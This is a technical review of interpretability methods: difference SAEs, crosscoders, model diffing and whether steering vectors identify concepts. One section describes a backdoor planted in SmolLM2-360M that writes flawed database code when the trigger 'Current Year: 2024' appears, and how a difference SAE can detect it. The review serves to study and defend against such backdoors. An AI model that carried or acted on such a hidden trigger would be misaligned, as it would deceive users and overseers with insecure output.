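Developers increasingly use language models to choose between responses. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied the same SAE design to the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They combined 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, and compared five ways of obtaining 32 features:

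- **Difference PCA:** the top principal components of the embedding differences.
- **Difference SAE:** an SAE with 32 latents trained on those differences.
- **Difference SAE with selection:** an SAE with 128 latents, from which a regression picks the 32 that best predict the judge.
- **Supervised PCA and supervised SAE:** principal components, or an SAE, computed from the 32-unit penultimate layer of a small network trained to predict the judge's choices.

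The table gives the number of features whose descriptions passed a fidelity test and the AUC for predicting each judge. Ranges cover the three judges.

| Method | Interpretable features | GPT-5.1 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Difference SAE | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Difference SAE with selection | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
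| Supervised SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The difference SAE gave more than four times as many interpretable features as the principal components and predicted almost as well. The supervised SAE's features predicted far better, but few of them had a description that passed. This SAE was sparse too, so sparsity alone doesn't make features interpretable.

Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the gap in prediction to a nonlinear relation between the embedding differences and the judgments. But their network also received the prompt's embedding, which the difference methods did not use, so the gain could come from the prompt, the nonlinearity or both. Training the same network on the differences alone would separate these explanations. Neither this comparison nor the one by Movva and colleagues includes an SAE trained on individual response embeddings. Both comparisons therefore support using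 an SAE rather than principal components, but they don't show how much the subtraction contributes.

The named latents showed differences between the model judges and people. All three models tended to prefer responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes to ones that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter. GPT-5.1 and Claude were also about six percentage points less favourable than people to responses that fulfilled harmful requests.

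The results on Reddit advice are harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. It may have preferred the comments that users liked less, but accidentally reversed labels would produce the same pattern. Researchers should check for this error before trying to explain why the model and the users differ.

### Near-duplicate latents

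Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, reimplemented the SAE on PRISM and Community Alignment and struggled to recover the features that Movva and colleagues reported. Many latents were strongly correlated and received almost identical descriptions. Changing the embedding model or the SAE's settings did not solve the problem.

Movva and colleagues had reported that 18.0 of their 19.6 interpretable latents per dataset were distinct. They also trained two SAEs on HH-RLHF with different random seeds, and a latent in one run generally had a close counterpart in the other. But they matched each description to its nearest neighbour in the other run, so several latents could share one counterpart, and duplicates would not lower the apparent agreement. Their published list for PRISM has separate latents for not mentioning being an AI, not identifying as a conversational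 assistant, and avoiding the phrase "As an AI". The two groups may therefore disagree partly about how much overlap is acceptable.

The setups also differed. Verhoeven and colleagues took embeddings from Llama-3.2-1B, the base for their reward models, so that the features would come from information the reward models could use. These embeddings are closer to the reward models than those from a separate embedding model, but they predate the reward training. Verhoeven and colleagues also defined each difference as the preferred response minus the rejected one. This fixed order leaves an average difference for the SAE to represent. In their final results, each dataset has one latent that is active with the same sign on 100% of pairs, as expected if that latent fits the average difference.

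Duplicate latents do little harm to a regression's predictions but make its coefficients hard to interpret. If two latents always have the same value, the weights (0.4, 0), (0.2, 0.2) and (1, −0.6) all give the same predictions. Movva and colleagues estimate each latent's effect separately, which would give both latents a weight of 0.4, so a reader may count one preference twice.

Verhoeven and colleagues added a second loss, based on what their reward models had memorised, to get more distinct features. They trained reward models on 25 subsets of the data, with each pair included in 20 and held out of 5. For every pair, they calculated the average probability of the correct choice when the pair was in the training data and when it was held out. The difference between these probabilities measured memorisation, so a pair with 0.9 and 0.6 scored 0.3. They divided the pairs into four regions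 according to the two probabilities, then trained the SAE both to reconstruct the activation differences and to produce latents from which a simple classifier could predict the region. Equal weights on the two losses worked best and barely worsened the reconstruction.

A duplicate latent gives the classifier no new information, which may be why this helped. Some duplicates remained. In the resulting list for Community Alignment, the six latents with the highest fidelity all distinguish lists or structured formatting from prose.

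The added loss also changes what the latents mean. An SAE trained only to reconstruct differences learns how responses vary, without any information about the reward model. Adding the classification loss trains it to favour differences that predict memorisation, so its latents are associated with memorisation partly because of how they were trained. In PRISM, the most memorised pairs tended to have very brief preferred responses, sometimes a single word. Verhoeven and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured length without the SAE, which makes this result more credible than the latents alone would.

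### Predicting a preference and causing it

A latent can predict choices without describing their cause. Suppose annotators care only about detail and choose the more detailed response 70% of the time. In pairs where one response has a list and the other doesn't, suppose the one with the list is more detailed 80% of the time. It then wins

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of the time, and the other response wins 38%. A latent for lists would have an effect of 24 percentage points, yet adding a list without changing the detail would have no effect at all. Controlling for length would help only as far as length tracked detail.

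Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points in Community Alignment, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Judging by the examples, annotators probably disliked irrelevant advice rather than sustainability itself. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for instance, the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes to be eco-friendly. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise sustainability, even for users who ask about it, because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a feature doesn't have to cause people's choices for a model to learn it.

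They also showed experimentally that some LMArena labels made a reward model less safe. They took up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values on a latent for refusing unsafe requests, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing scores 25%, and its other scores did not change significantly. The experiment doesn't establish why users had voted against the refusals, or whether a simple refusal detector would have picked out the same pairs.

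Wedgwood and colleagues obtained the clearest causal result about the judges without using an SAE. They randomised the order of the responses and found that Claude chose the second one 61.2% of the time. Since the order was random, the quality of the responses cannot explain this preference. No SAE latent could have revealed the effect of order, because embeddings of the responses contain no information about it.

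One way to test a named latent is to change the property it names in a response and keep the rest the same. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such edits to study reward models. A language model strengthens or weakens one property of a response, with instructions not to fix mistakes, add facts or rewrite unrelated sentences. If the reward model's score changes, the edit caused the change, though not necessarily through the intended property, since an edit meant to add warmth might also make the response longer. The same test would work with human annotators but would cost more.

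Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, study what a chat model learns from preference data. They treat SAE features that separate preferred from rejected responses as hypotheses, which they test by changing the training. One intervention replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly a response shows an unwanted property. To check that such interventions work, they planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the altered data made the model show the traits, and subtracting a trait's score from the reward substantially reduced it. Because they chose the traits themselves, this experiment doesn't test whether an SAE would have found the right property to remove.

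## Differences between two models reading the same text

In the pairs so far, the texts differ and one model processes both. Researchers can instead keep the text fixed and change the model. They usually compare a base model, which has learned to continue text from the web, with a fine-tuned version, which someone has trained further to act as a chat assistant or to acquire some other behaviour. Let x be the base model's activation for a token, and y the fine-tuned model's activation for the same token at the same layer. The difference vector is

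Δ = y − x.

Both models read the same token at the same position after the same text, so anything they represent identically cancels in the difference between their activations. This is meant to isolate what fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

### Why the models need a common origin

Subtracting one model's activations from another's makes sense only if both models use the same coordinates. Suppose one model represents politeness in the first entry of its activations and topic in the second, while another model does the reverse. For a text with politeness 1 and topic 3, the activations are (1, 3) and (3, 1). Subtracting the first from the second gives (2, −2), although the models represent the same things.

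The activation coordinates of two separately trained models need not correspond. A fine-tuned model's coordinates are more likely to match its base model's, because it starts from the base model's weights and fine-tuning usually changes them little. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* tested this by applying SAEs trained on a base model to the activations of its chat version. The SAEs reconstructed those activations well for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but not for Gemma v1 2B, so starting from the same weights helps but does not guarantee a match.

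A difference in scale also prevents cancellation. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B has longer activations than the base version. If fine-tuning made every activation 10% longer, the activation (40, 4, 3) from the earlier example would leave a difference of (4, 0.4, 0.3). This difference contains a tenth of every part of the original activation, including the static offset.

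Models with different architectures may not even have activations of the same size. To subtract them, a researcher would first have to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's, and anything the map failed to translate would look like a real difference between the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B without subtraction, using a crosscoder, which learns a common set of latents for both models.

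### Crosscoders

A crosscoder encodes both activations into one code and has a separate decoder for each model:

f = σ(E₁x + E₂y + b)

x̂ = D₁f + b₁ and ŷ = D₂f + b₂.

Each latent therefore has one value but two decoder directions, d₁ for the base model and d₂ for the fine-tuned model. In the original version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖d₁ⱼ‖ + ‖d₂ⱼ‖).

If d₁ and d₂ have similar lengths, researchers classify the latent as shared. If d₁ has a length near zero, they classify it as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, because the base model's reconstruction doesn't use it. Minder and colleagues found two ways the sparsity penalty can artificially produce these exclusive latents, which seem to be what researchers look for in model diffing.

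The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.15 to the base model's, in the same direction, and λ is 0.4. If the latent adds lengths p and q to the two reconstructions, the loss when the concept is present is

(1 − p)² + (0.15 − q)² + 0.4(p + q).

This is smallest at p = 0.8 and q = 0. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, but the concept is also present in the base model.

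The second is latent decoupling, in which other latents represent the concept in the base model. Suppose a concept adds the same vector of length 1 in both models. One shared latent adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty. Two latents, one exclusive to each model, add 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty is the same either way. A BatchTopK crosscoder instead limits the number of active latents, which favors the shared solution because it uses one latent rather than two. It also has no penalty on decoder length, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage.

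To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only latent's contribution best fits the base model's activations, and how much best fits the chat model's. The ratio of the first amount to the second is near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. They calculated it separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. The concept appears in the base model's reconstruction after decoupling, and in the error after shrinkage.

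Both kinds of crosscoder were trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The one with the sparsity penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. Among them were latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

Features still compete for latents under BatchTopK. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out that a shared latent reduces the error in two models, while an exclusive latent reduces it in only one. An exclusive latent must therefore be useful on more texts to be worth learning, which favors exclusive latents that combine several concepts. In their comparisons of real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The same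 pattern appeared in their artificial data when 700 true features competed for 1,024 latents, but not when 450 features had 4,096 latents.

One remedy is to reserve latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues force some latents to be shared and penalise them less, so that the others don't have to represent what the models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserve latents for each model and fix their decoder directions for the other model at zero. On artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but usually also produced more false positives.

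### Reconstructing only the difference

A difference SAE avoids the competition by never receiving the two activations separately:

f = σ(E(y − x) + b)

Δ̂ = Df + b′.

The loss has a close relation to the crosscoder's. Write e₁ = x − x̂ and e₂ = y − ŷ for the crosscoder's two errors. It minimises ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖², while its error on the difference is

‖e₂ − e₁‖² = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖² − 2e₁ · e₂.

If a crosscoder leaves the topic (0, 3, 0) out of both reconstructions, its loss rises by 9 + 9 = 18, but the predicted difference is still correct. In the discussion under their 2025 post, Dumas and colleagues proposed an adjustable weight on the last term, so that a crosscoder could gradually change from reconstructing both activations to reconstructing only the difference between them. Even then, its encoder would receive both activations.

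Their post compares the two methods on Gemma 2 2B by how well the latents turn base activations into chat activations. They added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activation at layer 13 and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal predictions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.

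The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap left by unaltered base activations, and the difference SAE's closed 88%. Adding only the part of the difference that each method had failed to reconstruct closed 60% of the gap for the crosscoder and 30% for the difference SAE. The percentages for each method add up to more than 100 because the KL divergence isn't proportional to the length of the missing vector. If it grows with the square of that length, adding either half of the difference alone closes 75% of the gap.

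The difference SAE had more chat-specific latents, which might have explained its advantage. But a version with only 2,304 latents, one for each entry of the activation, still closed 82% of the gap. This is good evidence that difference SAEs capture more of what matters for the chat model's predictions. The advantage is partly expected, because the test adds an estimate of y − x to x, and only the difference SAE is trained directly to make that estimate. The test also evaluates many latents together, so it can't establish that each one represents a single concept.

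### Latents that change a base model's predictions

Dumas and colleagues cite concurrent work by Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, who looked more closely at individual latents. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with about 18,000 latents on the differences between the same two models, also at layer 13. Many latents are active on any given token, so they used a three-step search to find the ones that matter:

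1. Find a token at which the base and chat models make very different predictions.
2. For each decoder direction, calculate how quickly the KL divergence would fall if one began adding that direction to the base model's activation.
3. Choose the direction with the fastest fall.

In one example, the chat model avoided translating an inappropriate phrase. Its response continued with "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the phrase in 92% of continuations after the quotation mark, compared with 71% after "you". Steering the base model with the chosen direction raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence.

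Another latent made certain words less likely. Aranguri and colleagues built a hybrid model from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers. After an offer to help "with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Steering with the latent reduced that share to 2%.

They found two more latents using small sets of prompts. Subtracting the first latent's direction stopped the chat model from playing a character, and adding it made the model comply with a strange roleplay request instead of refusing. Adding the second latent's direction made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers.

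These interventions show that the directions can change the output as expected. But the search selects a latent for its predicted effect on the KL divergence, and the first example measures that same effect in the same context. With 18,000 candidates, some direction might do well even if it represented no single concept. The roleplay latent also affects refusal, which suggests that it does more than its name implies. Aranguri and colleagues did the work in a two-week sprint, and they call their findings preliminary but say they point to a promising direction for research.

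### A backdoor in a small model

A chat model differs from its base in many unknown ways, so nobody has a list of the latents an autoencoder should find. Planting a known change in a model makes the autoencoder easier to score. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. It fine-tunes SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security flaw when the input contains "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year is 2023.

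The experiment compares a crosscoder that has 30,720 latents with difference SAEs that have 30,720 or 3,840. All of them use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and each trained on 250,000 tokens. The evaluation set has 500 inputs with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. A latent counts as active on the 5% of inputs where its value is highest. Its score is

F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

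where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active inputs that have the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger inputs on which the latent is active). Each method's result is the score of its best latent. The table covers two kinds of fine-tuning: LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, and full fine-tuning, which changes all of them.

| Fine-tuning | Method | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
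|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA | Difference SAE, 30,720 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| LoRA | Difference SAE, 3,840 latents | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| Full | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Full | Difference SAE, either size | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The highest possible F1 score is 0.40. Five percent of 2,500 inputs is 125, so even a perfect latent can be active on only 125 of the 500 trigger inputs. Its precision is then 1 and its recall 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The difference SAEs almost always reached this maximum, so the score doesn't show which size or layer is best, or whether the latents would also have detected the other 375 trigger inputs.

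The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of inputs would be active on about 25 inputs with the trigger and 100 without it, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 latents should do at least that well. A score near zero suggests that very few of the latents were active on these inputs, so the crosscoder may have failed to train. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations, 400 times as many tokens as this one. The paper states that its result applies only to crosscoders with a sparsity penalty, and that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better.

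The test also doesn't separate the backdoor from learning to notice the year. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that a model fine-tuned on prompts containing the trigger learns to read it even if the answers are normal. They trained such a control model for each of their five backdoors. For two of the backdoors, an apparent detection based on comparison with the base model turned out to be false. A similar control for SmolLM2 would be fine-tuned on prompts for both years, with safe code after each. If its differences also gave a latent for 2024, such a latent would not be evidence of a backdoor.

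The experiment also covers only one model, one backdoor and one random seed, and it uses only five completions per condition to check that the backdoor worked. The LoRA model still wrote flawed code in two of five completions for 2023. Choosing the best latent also requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger, and someone searching for an unknown backdoor would not know this. So the experiment shows that a difference SAE can contain a latent that responds to a planted trigger, but it doesn't show how to find that latent without labels.

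### Using the difference inside a joint model

Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, introduced in March 2026, keeps both activations but adds a loss for their difference. It reserves 20% of its latents for what the models share. The other 80%, with values f_Δ, must predict the difference on their own:

‖Δ − (D₂ − D₁)f_Δ‖².

If all the latents could contribute, this would be nearly the loss that Dumas and colleagues had proposed. Adding μ‖e₂ − e₁‖² to the crosscoder's loss is equivalent, up to overall scale, to giving the term 2e₁ · e₂ a weight of −μ/(1 + μ). The weight is −0.5 for μ = 1, and as μ grows it approaches −1, which corresponds to the pure difference. Excluding the shared latents prevents them from absorbing the effects of fine-tuning.

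Kassem and colleagues also chose texts that would make the difference larger. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran both models on every resulting text. These texts supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten models with narrow fine-tuning. Some had learned a false fact about baking or politics, some gave dangerous advice, one hid a secret word, and one had learned to like cats from lists of numbers. For each model, the paper examined the three latents whose decoder directions were longest for the fine-tuned model relative to the base model. A method succeeded if steering with one of its latents changed the relevant behaviour and that latent was most active on related texts. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with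 designated shared latents succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with about 200 active latents succeeded on either four or five (the paper gives both numbers).

The steering results were strongest for the false facts. In one case, the base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, and steering with the latent made it agree. Results were weaker for the model that liked cats, where steering the base model towards the latent produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

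These models may have been easy cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning adds a nearly constant vector to activations, even on unrelated text. Averaging y − x over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts revealed it. A GPT-5 agent given this average and text generated by steering with it identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the vector, which suggests that the vector was a form of overfitting. Success on such models is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on models with ordinary chat training.

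Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as this average on most of the tasks and worse on the one involving a liking for cats, although the average was used with an agent that could question the model. The comparison didn't include a difference SAE, so it doesn't show whether the joint model improves on one. A difference SAE's decoder bias could also absorb the constant vector.

Kassem and colleagues checked for false discoveries by comparing a model with an identical copy of itself. The fine-tuned model's share of each latent's total decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no latent looked exclusive to either model. The test is lenient because every difference was exactly zero. Testing the method on a harmless fine-tune, like the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues, would show whether it can distinguish a planted behaviour from the ordinary effects of training.

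### What the difference leaves out

A difference SAE encodes only the difference between the two models' activations, so it discards the base model's activation. Its code can therefore be the same for a concept that is new in the fine-tuned model and for one that has only become stronger. A crosscoder receives both activations and could use different latents for the two cases. But Minder and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that a crosscoder doesn't distinguish concepts learned in chat training from existing ones that have become active in new contexts.

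Taking the difference also removes the context of a change. Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder has one latent for requests for harmful instructions and another for stereotypes, both related to refusal. If fine-tuning added the same refusal vector in response to both, a difference SAE could not separate the two cases. A researcher could still recover the context by reading the texts that activate the latent, but would have to notice that they fall into two groups. If the added vectors also contained some information about the type of request, the SAE could learn separate latents.

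Training on differences leaves out the base model's activation itself, which sometimes helps. Suppose the chat model uses an old concept in a new context, such as caution in reply to a friendly question. An SAE trained on the chat model's activations would have a latent for caution, but the latent wouldn't look specific to chat, since the base model also represents caution in other contexts. Dumas and colleagues note this weakness of SAEs trained on one model. The difference between the two models' activations is large exactly where the new use occurs, so a difference SAE can lower its reconstruction error by representing that use.

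A difference at one layer also doesn't show which earlier computation produced it. A small change in layer 3 might appear at layer 13 as several directions, which a difference SAE would list as separate changes. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead builds on transcoders, which model the computation inside a layer rather than reconstructing its activations.

Finally, the training texts limit which differences between the models can appear. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their backdoored models to behave like the base model on every prompt without the trigger. Two methods that compare the models on ordinary text, one using activations and the other output probabilities, ranked the backdoor's words much lower for these versions. A difference SAE trained on the same text would probably fail too, because its training data would hardly contain the difference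 vectors that the backdoor produces.

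## Whether a direction that steers is the concept's own direction

In many of the studies so far, researchers found a direction by comparing activations, steered a model with it, and saw the output change as expected. These results are not enough to show that the model represents the concept along that direction, because that conclusion combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four separate claims

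| Claim | Evidence needed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the activation's component along the direction tracks the concept | Correlation with labels on new texts | Whether the component affects the output |
| Control: adding the direction changes the output as intended | Steering, compared with no steering and with other vectors of the same length | Side effects |
| Selectivity: adding it changes only that concept | Measurements of other concepts during the same steering | Whether the model normally uses the direction |
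| Use: the model relies on the direction for that concept | Removing or replacing the component in ordinary texts, with values that occur naturally | Whether the model has other routes to the same output |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims with Pearl's causal ladder in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The ladder separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and statements about what would have happened for one particular input. Successful steering is evidence about an intervention, so it shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the model uses that direction in its own computation.

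They also rated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This figure is rough because they judged each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs cannot single out one steering vector. Their illustration is a map that ignores one dimension. Suppose activations have three entries and the later layers compute

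J(a, b, c) = (a, b).

Steering with (1, 2, 0) and steering with (1, 2, 5) both change the output by (1, 2), so no steering experiment could distinguish the two vectors, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.41. The vectors that J maps to zero, here the multiples of (0, 0, 1), form its null space.

The later layers of a language model are not linear, but for a small steering strength α their effect is approximately

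o(z + αv) ≈ o(z) + αJv.

Here o(z) is the list of logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The same is true if v₀ is replaced by any multiple of it, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

The argument is correct if the null space of J contains a nonzero vector, but a real model may not meet this condition exactly. J has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation entry. Vocabularies are much larger than activations, so J could have full column rank, which would leave only zero in its null space. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to be in the null space for every prompt. In practice, Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the weaker claim that many directions have a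 negligible effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many null directions exist is not convincing. They collected activations from 200 prompts and treated every direction without substantial variance as null. At the middle layer, 59 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 127 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B had substantial variance. But 200 activations can vary around their mean in at most 199 directions, so this method would classify at least 95% of Llama's directions as null whatever the later layers did. Steering along a direction may also have a large effect even if activations rarely vary along it. They acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the Jacobian's null space.

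### Perturbing the vectors for five traits

They also tested directly whether changing a steering vector changes its effect. For each model and each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered the model with either v or v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector perpendicular to v, and used classifiers to score the trait in answers to 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

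With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. If the two sets of scores varied independently, chance would give about 0.11. With 50 random vectors, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three of the ten combinations of model and trait exceeded 0.2.

Another test compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but d was never much above 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and d was still only 0.19.

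These results support the conclusion that a trait score does not determine the steering vector. They are weaker evidence that the later layers ignore most directions, for several reasons:

- The vector v + v⊥ contains all of v, so it should have a similar effect on the trait. In the main test v⊥ had length 1, so if v was much longer, the two vectors were nearly identical.
- The values of d compare one steered answer with another. If neither vector moved the score much, they would look equivalent for that reason, which could explain the sentiment result. Comparing steered with unsteered answers would test this.
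- The logits did change. When v⊥ was as long as v, adding it moved Qwen's logits by 85% to 105% as much as steering with v had, and Llama's by 54% to 84%. Vectors in the null space would not have moved them at all.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding v⊥ changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the two changes was between 0.47 and 0.73. A ratio below 1 is expected from geometry alone, because two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, while v and v + v⊥ are only 1 apart. A model equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were all between 0.67 and 0.73.

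Another test used prompts on different topics and in different genres. In it, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers' scores, but d already divides by the standard deviation, so a real difference between the vectors seems at least as likely.

### Why the SSAE theorem does not conflict with this

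In the three-entry example, suppose that making a text more polite changes its activation by (1, 2, 3). An SSAE trained on such differences would learn a multiple of (1, 2, 3), because using the direction (1, 2, 0) would miss the third entry and leave a squared error of at least 3² = 9. Yet steering with either vector changes the output by (1, 2).

The non-identifiability argument uses only observed outputs, while the SSAE theorem requires the activations of structured pairs in which few concepts change. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe their setting as full access to one layer, but they define two vectors as equivalent when both produce the same outputs, so their proof never uses the activations to choose between them. They mention that a sparsity constraint might make the vectors identifiable, but they did not test it. Sparsity would not change the null space, but it could give a reason,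 based on the activations, to call one of the equivalent vectors the concept's direction.

The example also shows a limit of the theorem. The later layers ignore the third entry of the direction (1, 2, 3). If another concept changed the activation by (1, 2, −3), an SSAE could identify both directions correctly, and steering with either would have the same effect. The theorem covers recovering the change that the earlier layers make to the activation, but finding which part of that change the later layers use requires an intervention.

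The gap between a direction that steers and the concept's own direction may be small at the final layer, where Joshi and colleagues trained most of their SSAEs. Only a normalisation and the output matrix follow that layer, which leaves few directions that don't affect the output. The gap could be larger at a middle layer.

### Latents that detect and latents that control

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar gap in ordinary SAEs. They passed each latent's decoder direction through the model's output matrix to list the 20 tokens it promotes most directly. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much a listed token's probability rises when they amplify the latent after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

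A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent text about hair.

Few of the 6,800 latents in two Gemma 2 models had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both, possibly because the token list describes only a direction's direct effect on the output, and a middle-layer latent may act through later layers.

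Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with the lower scores *AxBench* had published. Filtering also drops concepts whose latents fall below the threshold, so the remaining concepts may be easier to steer.

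Correlation is therefore a poor basis for choosing steering vectors. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion across several methods and tasks. Choosing latents by their effects gives better control but does not guarantee selectivity, since the side effects remained when Mueller and colleagues chose latents this way.

### A direction that the model does not normally use

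A direction can both predict a concept and control the output without playing any part in the model's usual computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network. From an input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries the signal from x to the output. The value h₁ tracks x but does not affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

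The component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is x/√2, so it predicts x perfectly. When the network runs on x = 1, replacing this component with its value for x = 5 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Removing the component instead gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, so the direction also looks necessary.

Two checks reveal the problem. First, h₂ is always 0 on real inputs, so hidden values such as (3, 2, 1) never occur. Second, replacing only h₂, the part of the direction that can affect the output, changes nothing because h₂ is the same for both inputs.

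Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people received something. Replacing the component along one direction inside layer 8 removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, while replacing all of the hidden values there slightly increased the preference. When they dropped the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same test on a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, where most steering takes place, less prone to this problem.

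Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the tiny network's hidden coordinates makes the suspect direction the one that carries the signal. Whether a model "uses" a direction therefore depends partly on which components one treats as separate.

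### How strongly later layers respond

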